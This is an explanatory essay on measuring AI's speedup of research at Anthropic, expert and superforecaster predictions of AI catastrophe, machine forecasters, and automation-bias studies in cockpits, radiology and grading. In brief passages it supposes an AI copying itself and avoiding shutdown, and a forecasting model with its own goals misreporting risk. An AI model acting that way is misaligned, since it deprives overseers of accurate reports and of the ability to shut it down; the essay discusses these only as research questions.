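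A month later, Anthropic asked 130 employees about its newer Mythos Preview model, and their median estimate was that it multiplied their output by four. According to The Decoder, the company thinks the true figure is a bit lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a literal fourfold gain very unlikely. Such a gain would mean that AI is as useful as having every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour, including time spent in meetings and thinking.

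The size of the discount matters a great deal. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which research depends on both labour and computing power:

research speedup = (labour speedup)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, a fourfold labour speedup makes research 2.1 times as fast, which is above Anthropic's threshold. A twofold speedup makes it only 1.5 times as fast, which is below the threshold. If employees report a fourfold speedup when the true figure is twofold, a company relying on their answers would wrongly conclude that it had crossed the threshold.

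Kwa (2026) tried to avoid relying on self-reports by starting from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce, which had risen eightfold. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model gives a labour speedup of 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, and AI may simply write longer code. After adjusting for this and for smaller gains on the most important code, Kwa estimates a speedup of about 1.8 to 2.1 times. His method also assumes that people spend their time where it is most productive. That was not true of the developers in the 2025 trial, who kept using tools that slowed them down. Kwa acknowledges this problem.

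METR has since used Anthropic's internal data to measure the models' progress more directly, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that the models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In informal polls, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. By Greenblatt's formula, a labour speedup of 12 would make research almost four times as fast, so the polls look far too high, though the acceleration appears to be real. Cotra concludes from the assessment that Anthropic has probably crossed its threshold already. Someone who had dismissed all reports of large gains because of the 2025 trial would have missed the acceleration.

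The assessment is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

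A newer method measures speedup without relying on people's opinions or their willingness to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone had an AI model, the pilot measures the gain from using the newer model instead of the older one, not the gain over working without AI.

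## Forecasts of AI catastrophe by experts and skilled forecasters

METR could check the developers' estimates by timing their work, but nobody can do the same for a forecast that AI will kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. People in the field still often state a probability of disaster, known as P(doom). *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes two of them. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, calls 10% "not unreasonable" but adds that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

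### The 2022 tournament

The best-known attempt to get better numbers is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger and colleagues (2023) describe in *Forecasting existential risks*. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 people. About half were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other threats. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events in the near future. They went through four stages:

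1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Experts discussed the questions in teams with other experts, superforecasters did so with other superforecasters, and everyone revised their forecasts.
3. Mixed teams of experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other.
4. Each team read another team's summary of the arguments and made final forecasts.

Participants could win money for accurate short-term forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Payment for the long-term questions could not wait until 2100, so the institute also rewarded participants for predicting how the others would answer them, which is a different skill from judging the risk.

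A catastrophe meant the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters estimated a 0.01% risk of an AI catastrophe and a 0.0001% (one in a million) risk of extinction from AI by 2030. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100.

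Karger and colleagues found "minimal convergence" between the experts and the superforecasters after months of argument, and the groups disagreed most about AI. The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would combine into an agreed estimate, as Alexander explains in *The Extinction Tournament*. If each group had thought the other equally well informed, both should have moved towards the middle. Each evidently trusted its own judgement more, and at least one of them was wrong to do so.

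The choice of experts probably affected their median forecast. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Their attendance doesn't show that they are wrong, because people who conclude that AI is dangerous have a reason to go to such meetings.

### Two groups try to find out why they disagree

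The institute followed the tournament with a smaller project in April and May 2023, involving 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the concerned group, all experts, gave a median probability of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

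Neither group changed its mind much. Their main task was to find questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, participants estimated that learning the answer to a question like this would close the 20-point gap between the groups by only about one percentage point. Both sides therefore expected to still disagree in 2030.

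The sceptics and the concerned group agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause one of a wider set of outcomes, including a large fall in population or very low well-being. Much of the dispute was about how soon AI would become powerful and whether the harm would amount to an existential catastrophe.

### Which group was closer on AI progress

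By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, as the Forecasting Research Institute reports in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. On AI, the experts were closer, but both groups had expected much slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what happened:

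| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each result two to four times as much probability. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in their favour, but that treats the results as independent, and a single mistake about how fast language models would improve could explain all four differences. The institute also found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

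Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd (2026) notes in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. That summer, the best human and AI forecasters had put the chance of this happening in 2026 at 5%, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

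Forecasters made smaller errors about AI's effects on society. Todd and most others correctly expected no large changes in GDP or employment by now. Todd thinks his forecast of AI companies' revenue may even turn out too high. People who underestimate what AI can do may therefore not underestimate its consequences as much.

### The latest expert panel

The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. In May and June 2026, it asked about an AI catastrophe, again meaning the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table shows the experts' median forecasts. Those under two scenarios come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), and those without a specified scenario come from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*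 (2026).

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | No scenario specified | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

These figures give a rough idea of how much it matters that forecasters misjudged the speed of progress. Suppose the two scenarios were the only possibilities. Someone who gave rapid progress a 10% chance would put the risk by 2100 at 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%, while someone who gave it a 90% chance would put the risk at 9.2%. Underestimating the chance of rapid progress that much would make the risk estimate about three times too low, which is a serious error but far too small to explain the gap between 0.12% and 20%. The rest of the disagreement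 must come from what people think powerful AI would do and whether anyone could stop it.

The panel's 5% is well below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, even though AI has since improved faster than either group expected. The experts are different people, so this doesn't show that anyone has become less worried. The panel's median expert also gave a 62% chance that a smaller AI-driven disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, would happen by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in the panel's most recent survey, panellists forecast benefits from AI, including a ten-year rise in life expectancy if progress is rapid.

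### How wording changes the numbers

Another survey from June 2026 seems much more alarming, but it defined catastrophe more broadly. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists 24 kinds of risk, and its 272 experts judged that 18 of them had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, so a very expensive cyberattack would count. The institute's panel gave 0.3% for 2030 because it was forecasting the killing of a tenth of humanity, or some 800 million people.

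Small changes in wording can have large effects on forecasts. In 2016, Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed 352 AI scientists, whose answers Alexander discusses in *Through a Glass Darkly*. They asked some respondents when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061. When they asked other respondents the same question about every *occupation*, the date was 2138. The second date should not have been later, because a machine that can do every task can also do every occupation made up of those tasks.

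Grace and colleagues found a similar inconsistency about extinction in their 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Researchers asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment gave a median of 5%. Others were asked for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause such an outcome, and their median was 10%. The second outcome is one way for the first to happen, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but a twofold difference between such medians may reflect only the wording.

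Members of the public are even easier to sway. In a survey connected with the 2022 tournament, their median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to one in 15 million when the researchers changed the format of the question, so they probably have no stable estimate.

Reporting can also introduce errors. The institute had to correct *Introducing LEAP*, an early account of the expert panel, because it presented panellists' answers as the probabilities of different scenarios. The institute had asked them what share of panellists would later say that each scenario best matched events. Someone certain that the outcome would fall midway between two scenarios might predict an even split without believing that either had a 50% chance.

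### Accusing the other side of overconfidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the view that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote the standard survey of the psychology of judging such risks, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks* (2008). It covers overconfidence, including Alpert and Raiffa's finding that people's estimated ranges are too narrow, and other biases that could make people neglect catastrophes.

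Both sides can easily use the research on one of these biases. People tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. A sceptic can present AI catastrophe as a chain of six steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, which gives a 26% chance overall. A worried person can list ten independent routes to disaster with a 5% chance each, which give a 40% chance of at least one. We cannot learn from psychology whether a catastrophe would require many steps or could happen by any of many routes. Yudkowsky himself warned about this sort of misuse. He pointed out that people can match any uncomfortable idea to some known bias, and argued that they should first deal with the factual errors in the idea.

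Overprecision is probably the most relevant bias, because it persisted on both easy and hard quizzes. People who are nearly certain of doom can be accused of it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Anyone sure of that must also be sure how systems that do not yet exist will behave and that nobody will find a way to control them. People who dismiss the danger can be just as overprecise. The superforecasters' estimate of a one-in-a-million chance of extinction by 2030 requires great confidence about much the same things. They also gave only a 2.3% chance to an AI result at the Mathematical Olympiad that happened three years later.

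What wider uncertainty would do to each forecast can be calculated. Suppose a forecaster has a best estimate of how hard advanced AI will be to control, with a bell curve of uncertainty around it. A catastrophe happens if the difficulty exceeds the limit of what people can manage:

probability of catastrophe = Φ((best estimate − limit) / spread)

If forecast errors follow a bell curve, a best estimate three standard deviations below the limit gives a 0.13% probability of exceeding it, and one three standard deviations above gives 99.87%. People's 90% intervals usually contain the truth only about half the time, and correcting for that requires a standard deviation about 2.4 times as large. The correction raises the first forecast to 11% and lowers the second to 89%.

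Another method is to admit that one's whole way of thinking about the problem might be wrong. A forecaster could give this a 10% chance and assume that, if so, the risk is 10%:

new forecast = 0.9 × old forecast + 0.1 × 10%

| Original forecast | After widening the bell curve | After allowing for a wrong approach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 37% | 19% |
| 99.87% | 89% | 91% |

Both methods raise the very low forecast and lower the very high one. They conflict on the forecast of 20%, so the advice to "be less confident" doesn't help a forecaster in the middle. The results also depend on the fallback. If the forecaster in the last column had used a fallback of 0.01% instead of 10%, the lowest forecast would have fallen slightly. Sceptics can reasonably defend a low fallback, since people can imagine many disasters that never happen. Someone who used the bell-curve correction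 to assign 11% to each of ten such disasters would expect about one of them to occur.

Judging which side is too sure requires more specific evidence, such as the repeated underestimates of AI progress. These count against people whose low estimates of the risk rest on AI improving slowly, but much less against someone who expects rapid progress and thinks people will keep control. There is also some evidence against confident predictions of catastrophe, which usually include predictions about how governments and companies will respond. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who predicted AI's technical progress well have a much worse record on politics, geopolitics and culture, which increasingly determine how AI turns out.

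### Whether the probabilities are any use for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability of AI catastrophe and reject all of them. Forecasters can count similar past events, but no past event is similar enough to a takeover or extinction caused by AI. They can calculate from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with an asteroid's orbit, but no such theory of advanced AI exists. They can also use personal judgement, but nobody can measure people's skill at judging unique or very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these judgements, and should prefer measures that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk.

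The tournament gives them good support, because skilled and well-informed people read the same arguments for months and their estimates of the probability of extinction still differed by a factor of eight. In the follow-up, the two groups' medians differed by a factor of more than 150. The surveys also show that wording alone can shift the answers.

But governments cannot avoid judging the risk by refusing to state a number. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of catastrophe by a tenth. On a simple cost-benefit calculation, it is worth having if

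risk of catastrophe > cost of measure / (0.1 × loss from a catastrophe)

If the measure costs 0.01% of what a catastrophe would, the risk has to exceed 0.1% to justify it. Both the sceptics, with a median forecast of 0.12%, and the concerned group, with a median of 20%, should then support it. If it costs 1% of the loss, the risk has to exceed 10%, and only the concerned group should support it. The forecasts are too unreliable to justify the measure at the higher cost, but even the sceptics' median is enough to justify it at the lower cost. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the cheaper measure, because it is the sort of robust policy they recommend. Their objection is strongest against expensive or coercive measures that only a high estimate would justify.

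Harford makes a different objection, that a probability can be accurate and still leave out what matters for a decision. He describes a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not consider that people might want laptops. Similarly, someone who hears that the risk is 5% does not learn whether to prepare for engineered diseases, cyberattacks or AI systems that resist shutdown.

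### Why a good record on short-term questions says little

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, so their record may not settle the dispute. Sempere (2023) argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

Part of the problem is that waiting provides little information. If the concerned group's 20% were spread evenly over the years from 2023 to 2100, the risk would be about 0.29% a year. Their forecast would then imply a 97.1% chance of getting through the first ten years without a catastrophe, while the sceptics' would imply 99.98%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore favour the sceptics' forecast by only 1.03 to 1, though it would be a stronger test of forecasts that put most of the risk in the near future.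 A catastrophe would be strong evidence for the concerned group's forecast, but it would come too late to be useful.

Common scoring rules also penalise mistakes about rare events very little. Under a rule based on squared errors, a forecaster who says 60% when the real chance is 50% loses an average of 0.01 points compared with giving the real chance. One who says 1% when the real chance is 0.1% loses only 0.00008 points, despite overstating the risk tenfold. Forecasters can therefore rank at the top without having shown that they can distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, the skill that matters most in forecasting catastrophes.

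### Machine forecasters

AI systems now predict ordinary events about as well as the best people do. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, a 20-point lead means that the professionals gave the actual outcome a probability roughly 22% higher than the bots' probability.

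The summer difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.935), but that does not prove the two teams were equal. The p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the result rules out a lead as large as the one in 2025 but not a smaller one. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The choice of bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points.

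In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar tie on the institute's own test. But on the questions taken from prediction markets, forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters tested, including the superforecasters, reliably beat that price, so a bot can do well by staying close to it. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), earlier claims that AI had beaten superforecasters are doubtful because many came from tests on past events whose outcomes could have leaked to the model. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem by using events that have not happened yet.

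The institute has also begun to collect AI models' forecasts of catastrophe. In September 2026, the median forecast from four leading models was a 0.47% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The human experts on its panel had given lower figures of 0.3%, 2% and 5%, so someone who trusted the models over the experts would be more worried about AI.

The near tie on Metaculus is weak support for replacing human forecasters with AI models on this question. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) describes the spring round's questions, which covered events between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Like superforecasters, bots that are good at these questions are untested on rare, distant events, and they have no market price to follow there. The four models also disagreed, with forecasts for 2050 ranging from 1.5% to 7.5%. Their forecasts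 are not independent of human ones either. The models learned from human writing about AI risk, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model searches the web before answering, so it may well find the experts' own figures. A model that had goals of its own might also misreport the risk, and its record on short-term questions would not reveal this.

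Alexander also says that AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress, as people have, and that they may be worse at conditional questions, such as how a law would change the risk. Policymakers most need answers to these questions. When the institute tested the models about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. It is now testing them on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

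Machine forecasts of smaller harms should be easier to check. The institute also asks the models about AI incidents that cause lesser losses of life or money, and Harford suggests that people could learn something about larger risks from these. If the models predict such incidents well for several years, people would have good reason to use them when planning for the next ones, but much weaker reason to believe their figure for 2100, because a catastrophe might not develop from earlier kinds of incident.

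## Automation bias in flight simulators, X-ray reading and grading

Unlike a forecast for 2100, a cockpit warning can be checked now against another instrument. Research on automation bias tests whether people make such checks and whether they act on what they see. Much of it began in aviation, where machines are usually right and crews often have other evidence available when the machines are wrong.

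### Eighty students in a simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999, in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so anyone who didn't react in that time missed the event.

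Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and gave prompts on how to respond. The researchers warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong prompts, and said the gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly and failed to announce six. For the other six, it gave a prompt that the gauges or map contradicted.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce (omission errors), while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong prompts (commission errors). Aviation Today (2000) gives the same three rates from the published paper. Nine of 39 students followed all six wrong prompts, and only one followed none.

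The aid nevertheless improved the students' overall scores:

| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Announced correctly (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Not announced (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Wrong prompt (6) | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(Students without the aid had no wrong prompts to follow, and their total seems to count all six in their favour.)

The aid led to about 11 more correct responses, but also to about two missed events and four wrong actions. The students did about as well as if they had followed every prompt and ignored everything else, which would have given them a score of 88. They could have scored 100 because they had accurate instruments on the same screen, whereas the person in the earlier example of 100 cases may have had no way to tell which outputs were wrong.

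They did not think too highly of the aid, either. It was right 94% of the time, both in announcing events and in the prompts it gave, and the students' average estimates were about 81% and 82%. What went with following wrong prompts was a feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the map and gauges (a correlation of 0.66). Students who thought the aid gave more wrong prompts also followed fewer of them, although someone who spots a wrong prompt will both ignore it and remember it. (Skitka's text interprets this correlation the other way round, as if the students who found the aid most reliable made the fewest errors.)

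Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring, and found no significant difference in error rates. Across the experiment, crews missed 31% of unannounced events and followed 54% of wrong prompts. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so they were not monitoring full-time, but most organisations would also give a second reviewer other work.

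### Complacency as a matter of attention

Aviation Today reports that Skitka's explanations include mental shortcuts, the tendency to work less hard in a group, and deference to the computer as an authority. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey instead emphasise attention in their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. People have limited attention, and they shift it from tasks a machine seems to be handling to tasks that nobody else will do. Parasuraman and Manzey call the resulting poor monitoring complacency. Omission errors follow because nobody is looking at the gauge. Commission errors can have the same cause, since a person may skip the check or look at the contradicting gauge without taking in what it shows.

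The main evidence comes from simulators in which people do several things at once. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They caught far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it kept changing. When monitoring the system was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. Bailey and Scerbo later found that people monitored a system less well the more reliable it was.

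Skitka's tracking result fits this account poorly. If students with the aid had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have tracked the target better than students without it, but their tracking was not significantly different. They also reported as much effort. The aid may have freed too little attention to improve tracking measurably, or the students may not have used the freed attention productively.

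There is also a dispute about whether poor monitoring is a mistake. Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a failure does not prove complacency, because even an ideal monitor with several things to watch will miss some. Checking is worthwhile only if

chance that the output is wrong × harm from accepting it > cost of checking

As a machine improves, checking its output is less likely to find an error, so a sensible person checks less often. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 outputs from a system that is right 90% of the time, and catches 70 of its 100 errors. A better system makes only ten errors in 1,000 outputs, and the reviewer, now less attentive, catches three. The share of errors caught has fallen from 70% to 30%, but only seven errors get through instead of 30. This trade-off is bad only if the remaining errors are very harmful or the organisation was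 counting on the reviewer to catch them.

The argument is a weaker excuse for Skitka's students, because their aid gave a wrong prompt about one time in 16 and they could check it by glancing at the same screen.

### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

Radiologists train for years to see what is in an image, so they should be harder to mislead than students with a joystick. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 of them to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Each suggestion gave a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The AI did not exist, and the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build up the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly.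 The last column applies those rates to the final 40 mammograms:

| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | Implied score on the last 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Always accepting the imaginary AI's suggestion would have scored 70%. The two less experienced groups scored below that, and the most experienced group scored only slightly above it.

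Inexperienced readers disagreed with about 20% of the right suggestions and at least 20% of the wrong ones, so their disagreement had little to do with whether the suggestion was right. Very experienced readers accepted right suggestions about as often as the others did, but disagreed with at least 45% of the wrong ones. Experience seems to have made them better at choosing when to disagree, which raised the score in the 100 cases.

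The fall of up to 60 percentage points overstates the damage from wrong advice, because it is measured against accuracy with right advice rather than with no advice. Some of the 80% accuracy may have come from the suggestions. The rate of wrong suggestions was also high, at 30% in the last set, and the readers knew they were in a study. *Augmentation or erosion?* therefore treats the figures as a measure of how people respond to supposed AI advice, and warns against applying them directly to clinics.

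In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in a blood vessel, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, the share that inexperienced readers rated as normal fell from 63% without AI to 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the share fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, apparently by three people, so the lack of change among very experienced readers may be due to chance.

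### The same score from a colleague or an AI

People also defer to other people, and neither the simulator nor the mammography experiment compared a machine's advice with identical advice from a person. The two experiments therefore don't show how much of the deference was due to the machine. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the machine's effect by changing only the label on the advice.

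Researchers showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's five answers, a list of which were correct, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, while others saw one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, chosen at random, that the proposed score came from either a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then gave a mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the deserved score.

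| Proposed score of 5 | Fair mark | Average error, colleague's score | Average error, AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Leaving the 5 unchanged would have given an error of 3. When the score was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought an AI had given it. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the error by 0.3 of a mark, or 22%, after adjusting for teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. Without these adjustments, the difference in average error was 0.2 of a mark, or 14%. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

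The AI label had only a small effect, and only in one direction. Teachers left larger errors in lenient scores than in harsh ones, regardless of who had supposedly given them. Either seeing the 5 led them to give marks closer to it, or they were reluctant to give a student 2 out of 10. Much of what looks like automation bias in other experiments may also be a general tendency to stay close to any answer people have already been shown.

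Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect on harsh scores mainly to teachers seeing the AI as competent. Their evidence is confusing, because they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases. They also asked about ability after the teachers had given their marks, so the teachers may have adjusted their opinions to fit those marks.

The label experiment probably shows less over-reliance than a school would see. Teachers were told whether each answer was correct and marked only one piece of work, so their attention had little chance to drift. Someone checking the two-hundredth AI-marked essay of the week doesn't have that help. The experiment cannot measure the complacency that Parasuraman and Manzey describe, which builds up while a machine keeps being right.

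### Experience with the task and experience with AI

Knowing the task well usually reduces automation bias but does not reliably prevent it. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for ultrasound practitioners, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' performance overall but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

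Pilots have been just as easy to mislead. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, which Aviation Today describes, the aircraft's alert system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that they could check five other signs of fire, but nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right procedure but did not follow it, so an organisation that tested its overseers only with a written exam would have missed the problem.

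The difference between pilots and the most experienced radiologists may come more from the work than from the people. A radiologist's whole task is to look at the image that contradicts the suggestion, while a pilot has to go looking for contradicting evidence while flying the aircraft and dealing with a supposed fire.

Familiarity with AI is a different kind of experience, and there is less reason to expect it to help. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested its effect in national security scenarios. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, and participants could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Task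 difficulty and the adviser's described competence also mattered.

Horowitz and Kahn call this a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, but the label is loose because this result concerns how people use advice, not how they rate themselves. The researchers could not assign people different levels of AI experience, so those who know more about AI may also differ in other ways. The participants were also members of the public, not soldiers or analysts.

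The results for the Greek teachers give some support for the middle of the curve. Among those who rated their technological literacy highly, the AI label increased the error in harsh scores by 0.49 of a mark, while among the rest the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect was also clear among teachers under 51 and those with postgraduate degrees, but it did not vary significantly with years of teaching. The estimates for some of these groups overlap, so the differences are uncertain. Still, these results give employers no evidence that the most technically confident person is the right one to check an AI system.

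### What accidents can show, and the strike on a school in Minab

Experiments cannot put lives at stake, so researchers also study accidents. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examine incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences. They conclude that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users to make crucial and even obvious errors. Accidents are good evidence that this can happen outside a laboratory, but not of how often it does, because investigators rarely look at occasions when the operator or the machine caught the other's mistake.

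An accident also has many causes and happens only once, so nobody can see what the same people would have done without the machine. This makes it hard to assign blame for events such as the US strike on a primary school in Minab on the first day of the war with Iran in February 2026. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182, including 168 children.

US forces were using Maven, a targeting system built by the company Palantir. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Accounts of its part in the Minab strike conflict:

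- In March, a preliminary Pentagon inquiry pointed to outdated targeting data, according to reporting carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people.
- In July, an official told KEYT that the failures went back years and involved several layers.
- In September, International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) described an unreleased Pentagon review. It reportedly listed outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system as contributing causes.
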